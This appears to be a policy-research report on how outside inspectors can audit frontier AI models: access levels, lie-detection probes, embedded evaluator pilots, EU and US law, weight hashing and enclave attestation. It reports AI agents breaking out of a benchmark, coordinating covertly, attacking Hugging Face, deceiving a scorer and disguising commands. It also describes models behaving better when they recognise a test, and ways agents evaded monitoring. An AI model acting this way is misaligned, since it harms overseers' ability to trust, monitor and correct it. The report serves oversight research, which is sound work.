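Averaged over all amounts of data, the first visible hidden layer raised the score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, slightly higher than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and a simple logistic regression did about as well as the best probes.

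The models differed in ways the averages don't show. With only the text, the AUROC for a typical small probe ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma. On Mistral, deeper layers continued to help, and 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a higher AUROC (0.88) than 100 transcripts with one layer (0.85). An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

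The probes scored this high only on the kind of lie they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested them on models that denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, chose the wrong option on one, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On wrong options it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. For this kind of lie, the probes performed best with log-probabilities and modestly worse once they had access to hidden layers. Training on more transcripts also made probes with access to hidden layers slightly worse on new kinds of lie, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average.

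The probes may partly have learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. Llama's results fit this explanation because the drop was smallest for misdescriptions of character, where the system prompt could also tell the model to lie. A probe trained on instructed lies would therefore give the bank's regulator weak evidence about whether the model misleads applicants without being told to.

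The diminishing returns also apply to a narrow kind of access. Goyal and colleagues varied how many layers a small probe could read, and did not test steering, fine-tuning, gradients or training data. Two of their three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs. For hidden objectives, they cite *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* from Anthropic, in which a team with the weights and training data found the planted objective and a team with only API access did not. One team's failure is weak evidence about the limits of API access, and AuditBench, a set of models with planted behaviours, allows broader comparisons.

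### Matching the developer's own access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that outside evaluators need more access than most had received by May 2026, because a deceptive model that can tell it is being tested could pass every black-box test. Apollo Research asks for raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safety measures, and activations as a minimum. It also says that if a developer has used steering to make a model treat a test as real, outside evaluators should receive a steerable endpoint so that they can do the same.

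The best evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Removing remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow. Anthropic also suppressed vectors related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and found some increase in some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

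Other figures support the case less directly. Using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview showed unverbalized evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5% and verbalized awareness at a rate of 0.8%. A later analysis with natural language autoencoders found signs of unverbalized awareness 16% of the time. These rates depend on how well the tools work, and Donnelly and colleagues found that none of the tools they tried was reliable. Apollo Research nevertheless tells evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. This goes further than the evidence, which is mixed on how much awareness changes behaviour, though it may be a sensible precaution.

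Under the proposal's most general rule, parity, outside evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what the developer's own evaluations relied on, unless the developer can show that this access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Otherwise, a developer could support a safety claim with a steering experiment that no outsider can repeat. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows best what its tests required.

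However, parity alone would require little of a developer that never looks inside its models, and might even discourage such a developer from starting to look. The list of minimum access partly solves this problem because it applies regardless of what the developer does internally.

The findings of Goyal and colleagues weaken the argument for asking for all activations by default. An inspector who can read every layer but has no examples of the relevant kind of lie may learn very little. The findings do not undermine the argument for steerable endpoints, since reading more layers is no substitute for changing one.

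Developers have reasons to resist broad access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that even log-probabilities can reveal parts of a model's architecture, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parameters. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One proposal would have employees watch evaluators work, and another would bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

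Casper and colleagues reply that a company's own staff may be the greater danger, since developers regularly hire researchers from one another. They also argue that remote connections, secure facilities and confidentiality agreements could make the risk of leaks comparable to that of existing practices. But they acknowledge that designing a connection that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem, because some combinations of internal values would let a user reconstruct the weights.

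In some cases a narrower request could satisfy both sides. The Llama model in the lie-detection study has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per position, so its residual stream contains about 33 million numbers for a 50-token reply. A probe that used a 256-number summary of one layer gained most of the benefit. Such a summary exposes far less than a full record, though Goyal and colleagues did not test whether it would protect trade secrets. An inspector who wants more should be able to name the test that requires it.

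The table gives the least access that would make each inquiry worthwhile. The first three rows follow from the experiments of Goyal and colleagues. The evidence for the last row is much weaker, and even with the access listed there, an inspector could report only that a thorough search found no hidden objective.

| Audit question | Minimum access | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Do outputs differ between two groups? | Outputs, with many queries from each group | Too few queries leave an error larger than the gap |
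| Did the developer return the model's real response? | Raw scores and hidden layers, including the one nearest the input | Predictions alone give an AUROC of 0.50 |
| Does the model lie about a given subject? | One layer of activations and labelled examples of the same kind of lie | Text alone works poorly on some models, and probes can fail on new kinds of lie |
| Does the model behave better because it recognises a test? | An editable chain of thought, and a steerable endpoint for unverbalized recognition | Reading the outputs cannot separate the effect of recognition from other causes |
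| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Activations, steering, fine-tuning, training data and earlier checkpoints | The model may behave well in every situation the inspector thinks to try |

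## Admitting inspectors on terms that keep them independent

Once inspectors know what access a question requires, they still have to get it from the developer, which can attach conditions. Before the work starts, both sides have to agree on its scope, who chooses the questions, how long the inspectors stay, which staff they can talk to, and who pays them. They also have to agree on which conflicts of interest disqualify an inspector, what the developer can redact, what the inspectors can publish, and where the inspectors can take a dispute. If the developer decides all this alone, it can shape the result without asking anyone to change a finding.

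OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it most of that control. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's agreements with outside testers. Testers needed written approval to publish, and the agreements counted both the testers' own work product and the terms themselves as confidential. Read strictly, these terms required a tester to get OpenAI's permission even to tell readers what the restrictions were. In practice OpenAI let testers publish, including METR on GPT-5 and Apollo Research on o1, and said it reviewed their reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

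### The September pledges

Expectations of outside access rose after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic said it would admit independent evaluators, and in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Within days, there were proposals for what such access should involve.

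More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and pay them nothing that depends on the findings.
- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
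- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board unfiltered. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety.
- Developers can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a conflict.
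- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later by the non-profit research organisation, examines seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. The letter sets no minimum length of stay, whereas GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommends that developers start with three subjects: how they monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

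*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then published its own list, with four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This is common practice for security flaws, because attackers could exploit a flaw that is public but unrepaired. Without a deadline, however, a developer could delay an embarrassing report by being slow to fix the problem.

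### Five arrangements compared

METR began its work inside Anthropic in October. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

| Inspector and host | Subject | Access announced | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, with published assessments | Similar to an employee's | Possible under such broad access |
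| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some staff | Not listed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Yes |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | Not listed |
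| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts | Not listed |

Only Goodfire's agreement explicitly covers internal states, and it least resembles an independent inspection. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz writes that this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". The work may well make the models safer, but readers cannot learn from this arrangement alone whether a neutral party has looked inside an OpenAI model and reported what it found.

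The other three could still involve some white-box work. Apollo Research is to receive "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", and Transluce can use some of its own tools on the models it sees. Whether either organisation can record activations or steer a model depends on what OpenAI grants in practice. The agreements mention chains of thought and transcripts, but these would not reveal that a model knew it was being tested if it never put that into words.

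### Who decides what to look at

A developer that sets the scope of an inspection can decide its outcome by leaving out questions it expects to do badly on, even if every published answer is true.

Under METR's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI chose the subject of the inspection, its largest run of reinforcement learning to date (training in which a model makes attempts and an automatic score rewards the good ones). METR sets its own priorities within that run and designs its own searches and experiments. Letting a developer choose the subject is fairly safe here, because the description "the largest run" makes it hard to pick a flattering one. But the findings will apply only to that run.

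Apollo Research and OpenAI were in dispute over this issue within three weeks of the announcement. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company intended to give, and objected to what Chen described as an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, wrote that the access was too limited to assess the claims in question.

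The wording of OpenAI's announcement made this dispute possible. OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data for the first stage, without saying how many or who would judge relevance. Access to one part of one model's training could satisfy that wording, but it could not support the first of the four claims that Apollo Research set out to test, that training did not reward subversion. If a model goes through four stages of training and the inspectors find no such reward in the last, any of the other three could still contain one. An agreement that listed the models, training stages and records would have revealed the disagreement before anyone signed.

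### What six days at OpenAI could establish

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that even a productive inspection depends on its scope. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

OpenAI had been running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a known software vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to generate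 the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag in an unintended way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked and that stealing answers was a lesser motive.

The scope covered seven questions, on matters such as the order of events, how the agents collaborated, and why they joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its plans to prevent a recurrence. The researchers also had no mandate to check the claims in OpenAI's separate report on the incident, and did not see that report before it came out.

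The public can therefore learn a great deal from the investigation about what the agents did that week, but very little about where the behaviour came from or whether OpenAI has dealt with it. Apollo Research traces the problem to a much earlier point in development, which the terms largely excluded. METR's report does not assess OpenAI's safety. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, from October, came closer to doing so. Two researchers with deep access tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks, found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when they started.

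The evidence on the agents' motives also has limits. It comes mainly from the messages and from about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. An agent that expects a grader to read its transcript has a reason to write for the grader, although these agents often discussed cheating openly. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents successfully disguised some of their actions by making one command appear in place of another. METR describes all the disguises it saw as small in scale, but an inspector who receives logs from a developer should still ask whether the model could have altered them.

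### Time and conversations

The same investigation shows how a short visit can leave mistakes uncorrected. OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. They returned once to run more experiments and clear up questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and again because they had noted that the data was incomplete. On the third visit they learned that they had misread "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages. They had taken it for a phase of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that was organising much of the work. If OpenAI had ended their access after two days, that mistake might have gone into the final report.

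The 2026 pilots allow more time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives a six-week period from early December, with a more complete assessment planned for early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Neither pilot provides the continuous assessment that GovAI recommends, so a developer could, in theory, delay a risky training run until the inspectors had left.

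Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside inspectors find their blind spots. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a colleague's project would probably hesitate to come forward under that rule, because OpenAI would learn who they were.

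OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Some control is reasonable, because a company that has promised confidentiality to customers and partners can't let visitors read every message, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter makes an exception for such data. But approving in advance each person an assessor may talk to goes well beyond that exception.

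Formal permission may not be enough if employees fear the consequences of using it. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts as they used to. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, but the effect on remaining staff matters to inspectors either way, because people who are unsure what they may say will tend to say less.

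### Payment and other forms of dependence

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR took none for the Hugging Face investigation. Both rely on OpenAI for computing resources. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits for running models, a sum that few non-profits could spend on one short project. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer compensation to all outside assessors and never to make payment depend on the result, which would satisfy the Forum's condition on payment. A company that sells its services to developers would find it harder to meet the Forum's condition about other business. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

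An inspector who takes no money may still want to be invited back. In a footnote to its Hugging Face report, METR says its researchers knew that a harsh report could discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. The Forum's fourth condition would protect an evaluator against lawsuits and loss of funding, but would not oblige a developer to invite the evaluator back. Only a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill would remove that pressure.

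OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable when people will handle unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use them to keep out an especially critical researcher, since "confidentiality" can be interpreted broadly. The agreement would protect Transluce better if OpenAI had to give reasons for rejecting someone and an outside body could review those reasons.

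### What readers get to see

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its pilot, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use of the models, and whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

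A separate rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true, or if the team can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing a remark that was mistaken or out of context, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of any fact that exists only in its employees' memories. Readers would then learn only that something was missing.

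The right to describe these limits is the clearest improvement on the 2025 contracts. Apollo Research calls it "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. Transluce has a similar right and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then give the findings less weight where access was restricted, which they could not do when the terms were confidential.

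Even so, the grounds for redaction are broader than the Forum would allow. The Forum lists five kinds of critical interest, whereas Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include almost everything an embedded evaluator sees. METR worked under a similar rule in the Hugging Face investigation. Its private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and stated that, except where the report said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. That statement is useful, but readers must still trust METR's judgment about what was important.

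Employee-like access doesn't solve the problem either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic's models were improving much faster than before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, and the finding was unflattering to a company that presents itself as cautious. But with better access, more of an inspector's evidence is likely to be sensitive, so reports from deeper inspections may be harder for outsiders to check.

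Transluce accepted a restriction that redaction rules don't cover. Its team will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was internal, and METR's terms allowed METR to discuss it. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in an internal model, it could not publish them while the model remained internal.

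Transluce will still give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Disputes about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and Transluce can also approach the committee directly. These terms come close to the unfiltered communication with boards that the Forum asks for. But the committee oversees OpenAI from within OpenAI's own corporate structure, and the agreement provides no route to a regulator.

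### How far the pilots fall short of the pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had also said the pilot did not meet Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI has not yet done what Altman promised in September.

OpenAI's defence is that the assessors get the access their particular questions require. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing key safety claims. But this leaves OpenAI to decide what each question requires. Transluce, for instance, can ask for more access during its assessment, but OpenAI can refuse.

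Mowshowitz thinks the pilots deserve some credit because OpenAI hosted them voluntarily and chose credible partners. METR was also grateful for OpenAI's openness after the Hugging Face attack, when the company shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during an unusually busy period. If critics hold every voluntary arrangement to the full standard, the next developer may be less willing to start one. That is a reason to be patient with a first pilot, but it will weaken if the promised follow-ups have the same restrictions.

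### What the law compels

Without the developer's goodwill, an inspector needs a law that requires the developer to grant access. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Article 92 lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

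Article 92 mentions neither weights nor activations. A request for activations would seem to fit "further appropriate technical means", especially since the article even covers source code. A provider might reply that the Commission could answer its question with less access. The outcome would probably depend on whether the Commission could name a test that requires access to internal states.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The code doesn't define "appropriate" access, so a signatory could plausibly comply without ever giving an outsider access to a model's internals.

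California and New York have passed laws that require disclosure from large AI developers, but neither law gives anyone a right to examine a model's internals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also say to what extent outside evaluators took part, though they can comply with that rule by answering "not at all". SB 53 also protects employees in safety roles from retaliation when they report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't extend to reports made to outside evaluators, so an OpenAI employee who confides in an embedded assessor can't count on it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027,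 was amended to follow the Californian model and adds a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight in the United States, arguing that the government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. The EU's law offers one answer to that objection, because Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. An organisation such as METR or Apollo Research could in principle evaluate a developer's models this way without the developer's invitation. The Commission would then set the terms of the work, and the experts would have to negotiate with it for the right to publish.

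## Checking which model is being inspected and protecting its weights

An inspector examining "Model 4.5" needs to know that it is the same model customers use. Otherwise the findings may not apply to the model in use. The developer needs to know that its weights and methods won't leave with the inspector. Inspectors also need to keep their test prompts secret, because a developer that sees them could train later models on them, on purpose or by accident.

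A model's name is weak evidence of which model is being inspected. Tang points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026) that today's "Model 4.5" and tomorrow's may be different models, because frontier releases lack the kind of build identity that lets people check an operating system.

### Hashing the weights

A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common algorithm, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. Changing a single weight produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash of its released weights, and the inspector gets the same hash from the file being inspected, the two files are identical. Publishing the hash doesn't reveal the weights.

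A matching hash doesn't show which file a server has loaded. It also doesn't verify the system prompt, filters or sampling settings, which are not part of the weights. Fine-tuning changes the hash if it alters the weights file, but some methods store the changes in a small separate file and leave the original file and its hash unchanged.

A hash mismatch can be hard to interpret because providers often serve compressed copies, which store each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory. A compressed copy has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically. An inspector who examined the 16-bit original would need evidence that the findings also hold for the copy customers use.

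Tang wants developers to include a hash of the model in its identifier, record their safety tests in secure hardware, and place a copy of the model in escrow until it is safe to reveal. Outsiders could rerun the tests once the model is revealed, which might be years later. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the hashed model produced a given output without revealing its weights, though in 2025 these proofs still required a great deal of computation for large models.

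### Proving what a server runs

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Using enclaves to protect data during computation is called confidential computing. Attestation is the procedure by which the chip proves what software is running inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

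1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it.
3. Each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application.
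4. The inspector sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and all the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values. Only then does the inspector send any test prompts. The developer makes the same checks before sending its weights.

The expected values should come from public source code that anyone can rebuild into an identical program. Otherwise, the inspector learns that some fixed program is running but not what it does.

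The software usually loads the weights after it starts, so the attestation identifies them only if the software hashes them during loading and reports the hash. The same is true of a system prompt that isn't built into the software. Even a perfect attestation applies only to the server that produced it, so a developer could give the inspector a correctly attested enclave while serving the public a different model. Ruling this out would require the public servers to attest to the same hash.

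That may become practical. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI is testing a service that would let customers check such certificates before sending a prompt. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for a similar system.

According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat an enclave. This assumes that the software inside has no exploitable flaws and that the chip's secrets don't leak. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that manufacturers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed, which matters if the developer has the machine in its own building. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI concludes that confidential computing can't secure an entire system on its own.

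### Comparing outputs

Without attestation, an inspector can compare a service's replies with those of a known copy of the model. The simplest check, asking the model what it is, works badly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three other models a system prompt saying they were Meta's LLaMA, which generally disguised them.

Compressed copies of a model are harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by their compressed versions, but accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different models apart about 98% of the time. A statistical test of whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution also failed when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the compressed copy.

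Log-probabilities are more sensitive and can reveal even compression or a minor version change. But they vary slightly with hardware and software, and many providers don't offer them. A dishonest provider can also recognise likely test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

TokenRhythm Technologies designed a newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), for providers that replace only some replies. The inspector runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising it finds each token of a reply, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. The reply's score is:

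z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ is the average surprise under the model's predicted distribution for that token, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. Suppose a reply has 25 tokens, each with an expected surprise of 1 and a variance of 1. The expected total is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. If the actual total is 42, then z is (42 − 25)/5, or 3.4.

Honest providers use different sampling settings, which shift the scores of all replies together, so *API-TAIL* first finds the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) at which the scores add up to roughly zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

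With 200 requests per audit, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services considered honest. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected it. The test is designed to accept default system prompts and 8-bit copies as honest variation, so an inspector can't use it to detect either.

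| Check | Changed system prompt | Later fine-tuning | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | No information | Different hash, unless the changes are in a separate file | Different hash, however similar the behaviour |
| Attestation | Visible if the report includes the prompt | Visible if the software hashes all the weights it loads | Visible on the same condition |
| Comparison of text | Hard to tell from other honest settings | Visible only if the replies change enough | Usually missed |
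| Comparison of log-probabilities | Can look like a different model | Often visible with a reference copy | Often visible with a reference copy |

*API-TAIL* needs the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model. But an inspector with secure access could collect replies from the public service and have the inspected model score them. That would give some evidence that the two are the same, even if the public servers offer no attestation. (Activations can also help to detect falsified responses, as the simulated audits of Goyal and colleagues showed.)

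### What the developer stands to lose

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to rate the risks of outside access. RUSI, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts for it with support from Google. Its three tiers adapt the access levels proposed for the EU code. The main differences are that evaluators get the raw chain of thought only in the middle and top tiers, and that the top tier includes the weights. The middle tier also allows access to selected activations.

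In a separate matrix, Hurel and colleagues give indicative ratings of each type of access for each type of risk. Queries carry a medium risk of model theft, since someone can train an imitation on the replies, and a high risk of helping people bypass safety measures. Reading a model's internals carries a high risk of both theft and accidental exposure. Changing them is the most dangerous type of access overall.

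The matrix is too coarse for an inspector who wants activations but not weights, because it rates both together. The theft rating is high mainly because someone could copy the weights directly, which is impossible if the weights never leave the developer's control. The matrix also groups steering with fine-tuning, although steering alters a single run and leaves the weights unchanged.

Activations can still give a lot away. Consider a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, each with 8,192 numbers per position in the residual stream. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number:

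Weights: 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

Activations for one token: 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB

Tokens needed to match the weights: 140 GB / 1.3 MB ≈ 107,000

Limiting how much data an inspector can take would be a poor safeguard. An inspector who recorded every layer for a novel-length text would collect as much data as the weights contain. If the same amount came from running one short prompt thousands of times, almost all of it would be repetition. A much smaller record could be dangerous if it contained the right numbers.

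Much of a layer's work is multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W to get y = Wx. If W is a 2-by-2 matrix, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) return its two columns, so seeing both results reveals the whole matrix. Likewise, 8,192 independent pairs of inputs and outputs determine every entry of a matrix that takes in 8,192 numbers, apart from rounding errors. An interface that returned a matrix's inputs and outputs could therefore reveal the matrix after 8,192 tokens, less than a tenth of 107,000.

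Recording only the residual stream after each layer is safer, because the attention and feed-forward steps between two records are not a single multiplication. A thief would have to train an imitation of each layer, which would only be approximate. But the record for a single token still reveals how many layers the model has and how wide they are. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, say that developers can consider even the size of the weights highly sensitive.

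Interfaces can reduce this exposure by returning summaries. If a probe runs next to the model, the interface only has to return the probe's score, which takes up 2 bytes instead of the 1.3 MB of one token's full record. The 256-number summary that worked well for lie detection takes up 512 bytes, 1/2,560 of the full record.

The developer also has to limit which summaries an inspector can request, how many, and how precisely the interface reports them. Otherwise, an inspector could request each number in a layer separately and have all of them after 8,192 requests. These limits make it harder to look for something unexpected, since exploratory work often needs large numbers of raw activations.

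### Rooms, interfaces and enclaves

The least technical way to grant deep access is to bring the inspector to the model. Apollo Research has suggested a secure room of the kind governments use for classified material. The developer can keep the room's computers off the internet and check what visitors carry out, so inspectors could work with raw activations. Because the developer owns the computers, the inspector still needs a hash or an attestation to know which model is on them, and may have to let the developer see the tests.

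A restricted interface, such as a steerable endpoint, lets the inspector work remotely and returns only results, such as a probe's score at layer 40. The inspector has to trust that these results came from the right model.

Confidential computing can remove much of the need for that trust. A 2026 proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, combines it with a restricted interface. The design has three parts:

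- An enclave runs the evaluation on the model, with attestation for both sides.
- A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the inspector analytical signals without revealing the raw weights.
- A governed exit for data limits how much information about the model can leave.

The proposal also describes three ways to set up such a facility, each dividing trust differently, in the hope that reluctant developers will accept at least one. A 2025 proposal for "deeper-than-black-box" evaluation had argued that outsiders need to do more than ask a machine whether it is safe, and the newer proposal specifies the mechanisms for doing so. RUSI's framework complements this work by listing enclaves and no-export environments among the protections against theft, but it doesn't design an interface.

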